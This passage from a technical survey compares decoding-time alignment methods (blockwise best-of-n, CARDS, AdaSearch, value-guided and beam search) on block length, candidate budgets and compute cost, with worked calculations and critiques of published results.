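The block length determines how many choices a blockwise search makes. For a 512-token response, it makes 32 choices with 16-token blocks and two with 256-token blocks. The base model generates the same amount of text in both cases if the number of candidates per block is the same. Very short blocks do best in a simple mathematical model of the problem, but longer blocks did better in the two experiments that tried a range of lengths, at 32 tokens in one and 4,096 in the other. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which proposes its own framework, states that the field still lacked a rigorous theory of how often to verify during a search.

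### Why long blocks need so many samples

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* treats a response as m independently drawn tokens. Each token has a reward between 0 and 1, and the response's reward is the average of its token rewards. Let μ be the average reward under the base model, and suppose the developer wants to raise it to μ + ε.

If the program chooses among whole sequences, it has to find one whose average is at least μ + ε. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, puts the chance that a single sequence gets there at no more than exp(−2mε²). The chance that any of n sequences does is then at most n · exp(−2mε²), so the program needs on the order of

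n ≈ exp(2mε²)

samples before success becomes likely. The number grows exponentially with m because good and bad tokens average out over a long sequence, which leaves few sequences far from the mean.

If the program chooses token by token, the length drops out. Let each token earn either 0 or 1. All n candidates for a position earn 0 with probability (1−μ)ⁿ, so the average reward after selection is 1 − (1−μ)ⁿ. This reaches μ + ε when

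n ≥ log(1−μ−ε) / log(1−μ).

With μ = 0.3, ε = 0.4 and m = 32, choosing among whole sequences takes exp(10.24), or about 28,000, samples, while choosing token by token takes four candidates per token (log 0.3 / log 0.7 ≈ 3.4, rounded up).

The figure of 28,000 is an underestimate, because Hoeffding's inequality gives only an upper bound on the chance of success. An exact calculation for this example gives, for each block length, the number of candidates needed for an average reward of at least 0.7.

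| Block length | Candidates per block | Tokens generated | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 128 | 128 |
| 2 | 6 | 192 | 96 |
| 4 | 14 | 448 | 112 |
| 8 | 67 | 2,144 | 268 |
| 16 | About 1,300 | About 41,000 | About 2,600 |
| 32 | About 380,000 | About 12 million | About 380,000 |

For a fixed reward, a block of two tokens needs the fewest reward-model calls here. Long blocks need so many candidates to reach that reward that they also use more calls. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* raises the usual objection to single-token choices, that they need a reward-model call for every token. This objection holds when n is the same for every block length.

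The gap is much smaller for modest goals. Raising the average by 0.1 instead of 0.4 takes about six whole sequences or two candidates per token. A developer who wants only a slight improvement over the base model therefore has little reason to use very short blocks.

The same paper extends the argument to soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(reward/λ). For independent tokens, its bound for blocks should contain ρᵐ − 1, where ρ is a ratio of averages for one token, but the published version has (ρ − 1)ᵐ. In the example above, the published bound implies that the distribution of a single unselected sample almost exactly matches the target, when its true KL divergence from the target is 10.8. The error doesn't change the paper's conclusion, because the corrected bound still grows exponentially with block length.

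### What changes when tokens depend on each other

Real tokens are not independent. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) analyses a model in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and the reward is a sum of local contributions. The chance that a response of length m reaches an unusually high average reward still falls exponentially with m. With n = exp(mδ) samples, best-of-n approaches the best distribution whose KL divergence is at most mδ. Since the divergence of best-of-n can't exceed log n, reaching a divergence of mδ requires at least exp(mδ) samples.

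However, memory can greatly change the rate of growth. Suppose good tokens come in runs. A good token follows another good one 65% of the time but follows a bad one only 15% of the time, so the average reward is still 0.3. For an average of 0.7, Balasundaram and Rameshwar's formula gives an exponent of 0.107 per token, compared with 0.339 for independent tokens. Over 32 tokens, the leading term falls from about 51,000 samples to about 31, though the actual numbers are several times higher in both cases. Sequences that are mostly good are far more common when good tokens cluster, as they probably do in a reply that starts by refusing a dangerous request.

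Memory also makes it harder to choose token by token. When tokens are independent, the program can pick the token with the highest reward. In Balasundaram and Rameshwar's model, the best rule also multiplies each token's probability by a factor for the rewards that may follow it. If a user asks whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat, "Yes" may seem like the most helpful first word but lead mostly to dangerous advice. Short blocks therefore save samples only if the score accounts for the rest of the response.

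The most important assumption is therefore that the program knows the exact score. With a learned score, each extra choice is another chance to pick a bad block because of an error in the score. The assumption that token rewards add up is also unrealistic, since one dangerous sentence can spoil an otherwise good answer, but dropping it doesn't favor long blocks. In the earlier example, where all ten blocks had to be acceptable, choosing block by block still took far less computation.

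### The block-size test in controlled decoding

Mudgal and colleagues found that shorter blocks gave worse trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence in a version of the helpfulness and harmlessness experiment that varied the block length. They stopped at 32 tokens because they expected the efficiency advantage over best-of-n to disappear with longer blocks.

Part of this effect may come from how they measured KL divergence. They plotted the upper bound, which is proportional to the number of blocks, so halving the block length doubles the plotted divergence even if the responses hardly change. In the independent-token example, choosing each token from four candidates gives an average reward of 0.76 at a true divergence of 14.4, and no method can reach that reward with less divergence. The bound is 20.4, so plotting it would make this optimal method look less efficient than it is.

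This distortion comes mainly from identical candidates, which are much rarer at 16 tokens than at one, so the bound is probably close to the true divergence at both 16 and 32 tokens. Mudgal and colleagues did not estimate the true divergence, so exactly how much of the effect is real remains unknown.

A noisy scorer could account for the rest. Suppose the true values of 32-token candidates have a standard deviation of 1. If value builds up independently along the text, the standard deviation for 8-token candidates is 0.5. The table compares choosing one of six 8-token blocks, four times in a row, with choosing once from enough 32-token blocks to gain the same reward. The noisy scorer's random errors have a standard deviation of 1 at either length.

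| Scorer | Reward gained | Four 8-token choices | One 32-token choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.53 | n = 6, KL bound 3.8 | n = 108, KL bound 3.7 |
| Noisy | 1.13 | n = 6, KL bound 3.8 | n = 12, KL bound 1.6 |

With an exact scorer, block length barely affects the trade-off between reward and divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* proves that its ideal distributions reach the same trade-off whether they reweight single tokens or whole sequences. With the noisy scorer, the short blocks move more than twice as far from the base model for the same gain, because short candidates differ little compared with the scorer's errors. The prefix scorer in controlled decoding was certainly noisy, but its errors may have been smaller for short blocks, which would narrow the gap.

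Short blocks still require less generated text than long ones in both rows of the table: 192 tokens, compared with 3,456 for the exact scorer and 384 for the noisy one. Matching methods on divergence hides this difference, as it did in the comparison with best-of-n. For a 64-token response and a KL bound of about 2.5, a search with 32-token blocks can use eight candidates per block, while one with 16-token blocks can use only four, so the search with longer blocks generates twice as much text. The experiment supports 32-token blocks for a developer who wants to stay close to the base model, but it provides little evidence about which length gives the most reward for a given amount of compute. Son and colleagues made that comparison, and 16-token blocks did well.

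### Blocks of 4,096 tokens for long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so even a 32-token block is a tiny part of the response. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens on such models. At each of three compute budgets, 4,096 tokens worked best, and accuracy fell as the blocks became shorter. The models could write at most 16,384 tokens, so at the best setting the search chose among candidate blocks at most four times per response.

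The prefix score came from a value model with 1.5 billion parameters, which Wang and colleagues trained in four steps:

1. For each of about 50,000 mathematics problems, they sampled 14 solutions from four DeepSeek models of different sizes.
2. They cut each solution at four random points and had the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, complete it from there.
3. They labelled each completion correct, incorrect or unfinished, and removed the roughly 10% of problems for which no completion was correct. This left about 2.5 million examples.
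4. They trained the value model to predict the label from every position in the completion. Its score for a prefix is the predicted probability of a correct answer.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to define a "step" of reasoning, which is difficult for models that put line breaks in the middle of a thought.

The search extends many partial solutions in parallel. For each one, it samples two candidates for the next block and keeps the one with the higher value. It then chooses the answer by a vote over the finished solutions, weighting each by its value. The table gives average accuracy on four school competitions with 30 problems each.

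| Model | Budget, in full responses | One response | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Search and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 256 | 19.4% | 39.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 128 | 38.2% | 50.5% | Not given | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek 14B | 64 | 49.8% | 59.6% | Not given | 61.0% |

Most of the improvement came from voting. For the smallest model, the majority vote added 20.3 points, weighting the votes added 3.5 and choosing blocks added 2.5, or about three problems out of 120. Choosing blocks did help, since accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues picked them at random and kept the weighted vote. But when they replaced the vote with the single highest-scoring solution, the search no longer helped. This is a problem for alignment, because a vote over open-ended replies only works if a program can tell which of them give the same answer.

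The evidence that 4,096 tokens is the best block length is weaker than the wide range of tested lengths suggests. The published sweep uses only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. Wang and colleagues also chose the value model's checkpoint using AIME 2024, and then included that competition in the final average. They report that 4,096 was best on the other competitions too, but don't give the figures. The general decline in scores with short blocks is more believable than an optimum at exactly 4,096 tokens.

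Random scoring errors can't fully explain that decline. In the noisy-scorer example, short blocks wasted divergence but still gained more reward for the same amount of text. For accuracy to fall, the errors probably have to be systematic, so that each choice favours the same kind of overrated text. Wang and colleagues suggest that using an imperfect value model at every token may cause errors to cascade. In one of their examples, a solution built on an early, uncorrected misreading of the question still received a value of 0.337, higher than solutions with more obvious faults.

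The training data may have made early choices especially unreliable. Wang and colleagues wanted more cuts near the start of each solution, where success is hardest to predict, but their published formula puts fewer there. It makes the probability of a cut at token i proportional to √i, so only one cut in eight falls in the first quarter. If their code follows the formula, the value model was trained on relatively few early prefixes, even though a search with short blocks has to rank many of them.

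Some of the gain also came from shorter solutions. Up to half of the smallest model's responses reached the 16,384-token limit, often without an answer, and the value model counted unfinished work as a failure. Search reduced the average length from 12,793 tokens to 11,219. This effect should be smaller for models that rarely reach their token limit.

### The cost of reading a block

Wang and colleagues estimate that the value model uses 0.024% as much computation as the generator when both have 1.5 billion parameters. This is far too low, because they count the computation for only one token per block. The value model has to process every token in a block to score it, so even if it stores its work on earlier blocks, it does about as much arithmetic as a generator of the same size. For the 14-billion-parameter generator, the share is about 11%. Scoring is still faster than generating, since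 a model can process existing tokens in parallel.

If the scorer caches its earlier computation, the total amount of computation hardly depends on block length, although short blocks still interrupt generation more often. If it starts again from the prompt for each block, short blocks require far more computation. In that case, for a 16,384-token response, the scorer reads 2.5 times as many tokens as the generator writes with 4,096-token blocks, but more than 500 times as many with 16-token blocks.

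A search can also check less often without sampling longer candidates. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) varies the number of reasoning steps between checks, with ordinary beam search at one extreme and best-of-n at the other. Each candidate is one step long, and the program drops the weak ones and continues the survivors until the next check. With four candidates, one survivor and a check every four steps, it generates seven steps for every four it keeps, compared with 16 if it continued all four candidates to the next check. The saving depends on one step being enough to tell good candidates from bad.

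### One agent step as a block

An agent's steps are natural blocks to choose between. In *KARL* (2026), Databricks trained a language model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. At each step, the model writes a search query, a summary of its progress or a final answer. The decoding method samples two candidates for each step, and a value model with 4 billion parameters picks the one it rates more likely to lead to a correct answer. Because the choice comes before the query runs, the agent needs at most one document search per step, but the value model must judge a query without seeing its results.

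On BrowseComp-Plus, a test that asks for an entity meeting several conditions, a single unguided run scored 59.6%. With 17 guided runs and a weighted vote, the score rose to 70.4%, or about 25 more correct answers out of 230. *KARL* doesn't report a vote among 17 unguided runs of the same model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing steps. It also doesn't compare block lengths, so it doesn't show that a single step is the best length, only that a system can use single steps successfully over runs that may last up to 200 steps.

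A step is still a sensible unit, because two complete queries can lead to entirely different documents, while a half-written query gives the value model little to compare. This matters more than the number of tokens, which varies from step to step.

### What determines the best length

These results are compatible once we account for the quality of the score. A short block is worth using only if the scorer can detect a difference that will last. In a reply to a dangerous request, the first sentence often determines whether the model refuses, so a block of 16 or 32 tokens may be enough. A reasoning model may make a mistake and correct it 1,000 tokens later, so a difference over 32 tokens is a poor predictor of the final answer.

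The best block length also depends on how many samples the compute budget allows. With four or eight candidates, choosing after each block improves the response more than choosing once at the end, provided that the score is good. With hundreds, a search over whole responses can find strong candidates without blockwise selection, and it uses the reward model only on complete text, where the model is most reliable. Short blocks are therefore most useful when compute is limited and the score is accurate early in the response. Longer blocks are safer when reward hacking is a concern.

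As a starting point, a quarter of the typical response length is reasonable. It matches the best setting in Wang and colleagues' sweep, relative to the maximum length, and gives the search a few chances to avoid a bad continuation. For a 256-token response with eight candidates per block, the options look like this:

| Block length | Choices | Tokens generated | Scorer calls | Bound on KL divergence |
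|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 2,048 | 64 | 9.6 |
| 64 | 4 | 2,048 | 32 | 4.8 |
| 128 | 2 | 2,048 | 16 | 2.4 |
| 256 (best-of-8) | 1 | 2,048 | 8 | 1.2 |

A developer can then tune the length as follows:

1. Set the number of candidates from the compute budget and keep it fixed, so that every length generates about the same amount of text.
2. Run the fixed-prefix test of the score, described earlier, after 16, 32, 64 and 128 new tokens, and complete every continuation a few times to average out chance. Rule out lengths at which the ranking is close to random.
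3. Run the search at the remaining lengths on a few hundred validation prompts, with best-of-n as the control. If the system also votes or selects among finished responses, add a run that picks blocks at random, as Wang and colleagues did.
4. Judge the responses with people or a model that took no part in the search. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so smaller differences mean little.
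5. Among the lengths that perform about equally well, pick the longest. It needs the fewest scorer calls and has the lowest KL bound. If users need to see text quickly, pick the longest one that meets the time limit.
6. Confirm the choice on new prompts, and repeat the test after any change to the base model or the scorer.

Wang and colleagues recommend a similar sweep, but they first choose the value model by how well it weights votes among finished answers. A value model can do this well and still rank partial answers badly, so step 2 is worth the extra computation.

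## Variable segments and uneven budgets

Blockwise best-of-n uses the same block length and number of candidates throughout a response. CARDS (cascade reward sampling), by Li and colleagues, instead varies the length of each segment and the number of attempts at it. AdaSearch, from *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, keeps the block length fixed but samples more candidates for the early blocks. Both methods assume that the opening of a response matters most, which is true of some tasks but not others.

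### How CARDS ends and accepts a segment

Before drawing token t, the program computes the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution,

H(t) = −Σ p(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) · log p(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours a few tokens and high when many are plausible. If H(t) reaches a threshold τᵤ, the segment ends just before token t. Li and colleagues use a threshold of 3.0 for Llama-7B, which is the entropy of an even choice among 20 tokens, and 2.0 for Mistral-7B, an even choice among about seven.

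The reasoning is that a model's next-token entropy is lower in the middle of a phrase than at the start of the next one. High entropy should therefore mark breaks in meaning, where reward models score unfinished text more reliably. A length cap, such as 32 tokens, keeps segments from getting too long. Li and colleagues recommend adjusting τᵤ until each response has 5 to 10 segments.

The reward model then gives the prefix, including the new segment, a score r. The program draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 and accepts the segment if

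ε < exp((r − τᵣ(t)) / β).

If the segment fails, the program discards it and samples another from the same point. The reward threshold τᵣ rises with the number of tokens so far:

τᵣ(t) = r₀ + t · (r* − r₀)/L, with r₀ = (1 − α) · r(x) + α · r*.

Here r(x) is the score of the prompt alone, r* is the target reward for the finished response and L is the maximum length. The Llama experiments used r* = 8.5, α = 0.5, β = 0.7 and L = 128. With α at 0.5, the threshold starts halfway between the prompt's score and the target, so the program is strict from the first segment.

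Suppose a user asks how to remove a ring that is stuck on a finger, and the prompt alone scores 2.5. The threshold starts at 5.5 and is 5.5 + 16 × 3/128 = 5.88 after 16 tokens. The program samples two segments of that length in turn, with these invented scores:

| Segment | Reward | Chance of acceptance | Random draw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Saw through it with a bread knife, keeping your finger as still as" | 4.5 | 14% | 0.62 | Rejected |
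| "Rub soap or cooking oil around the finger, then slowly twist the ring" | 6.4 | 100% | 0.91 | Accepted |

If the next segment ends at token 36, the threshold will be 6.34, and a segment that leaves the score at 6.2 will have an 81% chance of acceptance.

Li and colleagues' claim that the rule keeps rewards at or above the threshold is true only as β approaches zero and the threshold becomes a hard cutoff. In their test, a hard cutoff raised the average reward from 8.71 to 9.01, but it also increased the number of tokens the base model generated per response from 744 to 1,090. A hard cutoff could also leave the program stuck on a prompt for which no segment reaches the threshold.

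Sampling exactly from the ideal distribution would require a threshold at the highest possible reward, so the program would reject most good segments too. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that exact sampling becomes infeasible as the steering gets stronger, and develops a way to set acceptance probabilities adaptively. CARDS uses a lower threshold chosen by hand, which saves computation but makes the program as likely to accept a barely adequate segment as an excellent one.

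One published result doesn't fit the acceptance formula. Raising β from 0.7 to 2.0 cut the reward to 3.50 and increased the number of tokens generated. Under the formula, a larger β makes the program less selective, so the results should approach those of ordinary sampling, which had a reward of 5.80. The code may differ from the formula.

### What CARDS costs and how well it works

Li and colleagues tested CARDS on HH-RLHF against best-of-20 and a method that scores every candidate token. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 10. Each base-model call generates one token.

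| Model and method | Base-model calls | Reward-model calls | Minutes per 100 responses | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 | 5.80 |
| Llama-7B, every token | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 | 5.82 |
| Llama-7B, CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 | 6.28 |
| Mistral-7B, best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 236.7 | 7.45 |
| Mistral-7B, every token | 128 | 5,120 | 244.3 | 7.57 |
| Mistral-7B, CARDS | 548 | 27 | 48.4 | 7.65 |

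Without search, the ratings were 5.26 for Llama and 7.05 for Mistral. CARDS improved on best-of-20 while generating about a third as much text or less.

The time saving may not carry over to a real service. Best-of-20 and CARDS both generated about 18 tokens per second, so the 20 responses were apparently generated one after another. A GPU can generate them in parallel much faster, and best-of-20 might then finish before CARDS, which has to wait for the reward model to accept or reject each segment before it continues.

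The measured gains in alignment also depend on which reward model scores the output. On Mistral, CARDS raised the guiding reward model's score from 5.05 to 12.49, but the Llama reward model's score rose only from 6.05 to 6.14. Safety improved little. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 93% for Llama and from 71% to 63% for Mistral.

Entropy may not be the best way to divide the text. When Li and colleagues ended segments at full stops instead, the GPT-4 rating on Mistral rose from 7.66 to 7.80, but base-model calls also rose from 568 to 880. They did not compare the two rules at equal compute. Full stops are simpler to implement and a reasonable first choice.

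Variable segments are awkward to run in batches because different responses reach their checks at different times. Li and colleagues address this by ending all segments in a batch together when the average entropy across them is high. With four prompts per batch, this lowered the reward from 12.17 to 9.74.

*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) instead checks every response at fixed intervals of 15 or 30 tokens. On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, CARDS had a higher win rate against ordinary sampling than STARS did (64.5% versus 60.2% on Llama and 69.8% versus 64.5% on Mistral, counting ties as wins). With 64 prompts per batch, however, STARS with 15-token segments produced 185 accepted tokens per second, while CARDS produced 120.5.

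That speed test involved very little search. Ordinary sampling ran at 210 tokens per second, so the fixed-length method can't have rejected many segments, and both methods won only about 51% of comparisons. In Li and colleagues' Llama experiment, CARDS generated 6.5 tokens for each one it kept. At that ratio, neither method could have exceeded about 32 tokens per second on this hardware.

Quamar and colleagues also argue that when a model is confident but wrong, CARDS lets it write a long false passage before any check. The length cap limits this risk, but they report an average of 45.2 discarded tokens per rejection, so they probably ran CARDS without a 32-token cap.

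### How AdaSearch divides its budget

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* illustrates the uneven budget with a request for a pep talk for a teenager who feels worthless and wants to quit school. It compares a uniform schedule, [3, 3, 3, 3], with a decaying one, [6, 3, 2, 1], each allowing 12 candidates over four blocks.

The best of the decaying schedule's six openings is "I'm proud you spoke up", which scores 0.92. The uniform schedule samples only three, and the best of them is "School feels useless now", which scores 0.70. The six openings score 0.92, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, so this draw is unlucky. A random three would include the best opening half the time, and would contain nothing above 0.70 only one time in five. The decaying schedule also allows only one candidate for the last block, so the program has to accept whatever the model writes there, a drawback that doesn't show up in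 this example.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* justifies the early emphasis with a measurement on 50 HH-RLHF prompts. The variance of the candidates' reward scores fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth. Choosing among candidates helps more when their scores vary more, so the first block should get more candidates.

But the measured fall in variance is too small to justify [6, 3, 2, 1]. The table gives the expected total gain in units of the first block's standard deviation, assuming that the values of a block's candidates are normally distributed and that the gains from the four choices add up. The last column uses standard deviations of 1, 0.73, 0.6 and 0.5. The third is an assumed value, and the others match the reported variances.

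| Schedule | All blocks vary equally | Variance falls as measured |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 3, 3, 3] | 3.39 | 2.40 |
| [6, 3, 2, 1] | 2.68 | 2.22 |
| [4, 3, 3, 2] | 3.29 | 2.44 |

The sixth candidate for a block adds much less than the second, so reducing the number of candidates gradually from early blocks to later ones works best, and reducing it steeply does worse than using the same number for every block. A steep reduction makes sense only if the opening also limits how good the later candidates can be, as when it determines whether the model refuses a dangerous request.

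### Results on eight models

The main experiments used 120 candidate blocks per response. The exponential schedule was [64, 32, 16, 8], the linear one [42, 34, 26, 18] and the quadratic one [60, 36, 16, 8]. For a 128-token response, each schedule generates 3,840 tokens, the same as best-of-30, but requires 120 scorer calls instead of 30. The exponential schedule has a KL bound of 8.7, compared with 2.4 for best-of-30.

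GPT-4.1 compared each method's responses with those the same model generated without search. It did not compare AdaSearch directly with best-of-30. Each cell gives the percentage win rate of best-of-30, followed by the average for the three decaying schedules.

| Model | HH-RLHF | HarmfulQA | IMDb, positive reviews | GSM8K, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 75.0, 78.8 | 79.7, 85.0 | 79.0, 89.0 | 32.3, 39.9 |
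| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7, 78.0 | 75.4, 89.4 | 82.4, 90.0 | 62.7, 77.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7, 80.1 | 83.0, 90.7 | 82.0, 84.1 | 53.7, 77.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.0, 74.7 | 78.0, 88.9 | 78.0, 82.5 | 75.0, 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 75.7, 77.0 | 78.0, 86.9 | 77.6, 88.7 | 29.3, 42.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 70.7, 77.0 | 79.0, 86.7 | 86.0, 90.7 | 21.7, 19.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 69.3, 76.8 | 82.9, 87.9 | 89.2, 90.0 | 84.0, 89.7 |
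| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 61.7, 73.2 | 76.9, 84.5 | 72.6, 73.7 | 82.0, 85.7 |

AdaSearch has the higher figure in 31 of 32 cells, and Pythia on mathematics is the exception. Most of the improvement comes from choosing in blocks rather than from the uneven budget. The averages over the eight models make this clear ("growth" reverses the decaying schedules, so the last block gets the most candidates):

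| Dataset | Best-of-30 | Growth | Uniform | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.5 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 76.9 |
| HarmfulQA | 79.1 | 83.3 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| IMDb | 80.8 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 86.1 |
| GSM8K | 55.1 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.4 |

Uniform blocks gain 4 to 8 points over best-of-30, and the decaying schedules add only 1.2 to 1.6 more. An average lead that small is weak evidence that decay beats a uniform schedule, because results from nearly identical schedules can differ by more than 10 points. The exponential and quadratic schedules differ by just four candidates in each of the first two blocks, yet Qwen's win rate on HarmfulQA was 95.3% with one and 83.6% with the other. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.3% and 73.0% with the same two schedules.

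On the harmlessness tasks, the judge was asked only which response was less harmful, so an evasive answer could win. This weakens the paper's claim that small models with AdaSearch outperform Llama-405B, which they beat in 71% to 85% of comparisons on HH-RLHF.

The mathematics figures are harder to interpret. The judge had to pick a winner every time, so two equally good methods should each win 50% of comparisons. Pythia's 19% win rate would mean that search made its answers much worse. The paper attributes this to the weaker models' limited reasoning ability, but that would explain low accuracy, not a low win rate against the same model.

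An ablation varied the decay rate γ, the ratio of each block's candidate count to the previous block's. Rates of 0.4 to 0.6 did best, and the combined rate of wins and ties peaked at 96% with γ at 0.4. Performance was worse at 0.1, which gives nine tenths of the candidates to the first block, and at 0.9, which spreads them almost evenly across blocks. Ablations in the paper used 50 prompts by default, so the exact peak means little.

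AdaBeam applies the same idea to beam search by varying the beam width from block to block. If the program samples kᵢ continuations from each of the kᵢ₋₁ prefixes it holds and keeps kᵢ of the results, it generates kᵢ₋₁ × kᵢ candidates for block i. Widths of [6, 3, 2, 1] therefore give 6 + 18 + 6 + 2 = 32 candidates, and [3, 3, 3, 3] give 30. On HH-RLHF, decaying widths beat uniform ones on all four models tested, by 1.7 to 5.4 points. This is better evidence for emphasizing early blocks than the single-prefix results, but it covers only harmlessness.

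### Do openings deserve the most search?

Reward scores for DeepSeek-7B, one of the eight models, give the claim mixed support:

| Method | Harmlessness | Positive sentiment | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Best-of-30 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Decay | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Growth | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.27 |

On harmlessness, where openings should matter most, the schedule that favours late blocks scored higher than the uniform one, which fell below best-of-30. These gaps of only 0.01 or 0.02 don't prove that late search is better, but they don't support a consistent advantage for early search either.

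The harmlessness scorer, an ordinary preference model, also limits the benefit of the exponential schedule. The schedule uses 53% of its candidates on the first block, where the scores had a correlation of only 0.51 with the final reward. Going from 30 candidates to 64 raises the best score by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but with that correlation only about half of the gain would carry over to the finished response.

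Growth schedules are also at a disadvantage when replies end early, regardless of how important late text is. If a reply ends in the second block, [8, 16, 32, 64] has used only 24 of its 120 candidates, while [64, 32, 16, 8] has used 96. A fair test would move the unused candidates to other blocks or compare only full-length responses.

Studies of mathematical reasoning disagree about where mistakes do the most damage. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that final accuracy on competition problems was 40% lower when the first reasoning step led to a wrong answer. When they wrote a wrong answer into a correct solution and gave it to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as its own first step, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5%. But that step contained a whole solution, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary first steps. In a separate test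 with faulty first steps, accuracy fell by 4 to 11 points for most models but did not fall for the largest, Qwen3-235B.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, inserted errors at different steps of correct solutions and found that late errors were more likely to make the answer wrong. This is unsurprising for short problems, because no later step can correct a mistake in the last one. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), which simulated hardware faults during generation, found instead that models recovered less often from early faults. In one problem it examined closely, faults at most positions were harmless, and faults at two steps caused nearly all the damage.

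Problem difficulty may matter more than position. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted a faulty step into correct reasoning by Gemma-2-9B. The error reached the final answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 40.9% of the time on the harder BIG-Bench Hard. A schedule tuned on easy problems may therefore be wrong for hard ones.

### When to spend more on the end

Long summaries are the clearest case for using search late in a response. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided summaries into fifths and checked each part against the source document. For Llama-3.1-8B with documents of about 8,000 tokens, faithfulness fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Most other models showed the same pattern, but Mistral-7B was often least faithful at the start. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in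 Longer Responses* (2025) similarly reports that models invent more objects late in image descriptions.

Extra candidates help there only if the scorer can detect the fault. A general preference model may reward a fluent ending that the source doesn't support, so a summary needs a scorer that checks each claim against the source.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* suggests two more cases, a plot twist in a story and the final return statement in a program. Safety can also depend on late text. A reply can start with a warning and then give dangerous instructions, and a schedule with only one candidate for the last block can't avoid that ending.

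A uniform schedule is the sensible default. A developer who wants to improve on it can measure how much each choice matters:

1. Sample and complete next blocks as in the fixed-prefix test, with about 50 prefixes per block position and eight blocks per prefix, and average each block's final reward over several completions.
2. For each position, compute the standard deviation of those averages among blocks with the same prefix.
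3. Give every position one candidate, then assign the rest one at a time to the position where the next candidate gains most. With normally distributed values, the second candidate adds 0.56 standard deviations, the third 0.28, the fourth 0.18 and the fifth 0.13.
4. Compare the result with the uniform schedule on new prompts, at the same number of generated tokens.

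## Keeping several prefixes alive: beam and tree search

Blockwise best-of-n keeps one prefix, so a single scoring error can discard the opening of the best response. A search that keeps several prefixes can retain that opening despite the error. Suppose a program samples 128 openings and would complete each one once. Its partial scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the final scores, about what *Adaptive Blockwise Search* found after the first block. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the opening of the best response has the highest partial score about 10% of the time, but it is among the top 32 about 76% of the time.

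Extra prefixes take up GPU memory and divide the sampling budget. If the program keeps W prefixes and samples K continuations of each, it generates WK tokens for every token of the response. A budget of 16 allows one prefix with 16 continuations, four prefixes with four each, or eight with two each.

### How the survivors become alike

Beam search ranks the continuations of all its prefixes together, so all the continuations it keeps can come from one strong prefix. In an invented example, a user asks how to treat a small burn, and the program keeps two prefixes.

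| Prefix | Continuation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Cool the burn under running water" | "for twenty minutes, then cover it" | **0.9** |
| "Cool the burn under running water" | "for twenty minutes and keep it clean" | **0.8** |
| "Take off any rings near the burn" | "before the skin starts to swell" | 0.7 |
| "Take off any rings near the burn" | "and rub some butter into it" | 0.1 |

The program still holds two prefixes, but both begin with the running water, so it can no longer return a response that opens with the rings.

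This happens often even when the scores contain no information. If the survivors were drawn at random from the WK candidates, any two would share a parent with probability (K−1)/(WK−1). The last column follows the survivors through ten chunks of text.

| Prefixes kept | Continuations of each | Two survivors share a parent | Two survivors have different first chunks after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 47% | 0.3% |
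| 4 | 4 | 20% | 13% |
| 8 | 2 | 7% | 54% |

Real scores speed this up because siblings share most of their text and so tend to score alike. A narrow beam therefore protects against recent mistakes but does little about a bad opening.

One remedy is to keep only one child of each parent. The value-guided search of Wang and colleagues does this by keeping the better of two continuations of every prefix. All the openings survive, but the program keeps using compute on the weak ones.

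### Chunk-level beam search with a small guide

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, steer a large frozen model with two small ones, a tuned model and its untuned version. Their chunk-level beam search repeats three steps until every kept response is complete:

1. For each of the W prefixes, it samples K chunks of L tokens from the large model.
2. It scores each of the WK results by the log-ratio between the small tuned and untuned models.
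3. It keeps the W results with the highest scores.

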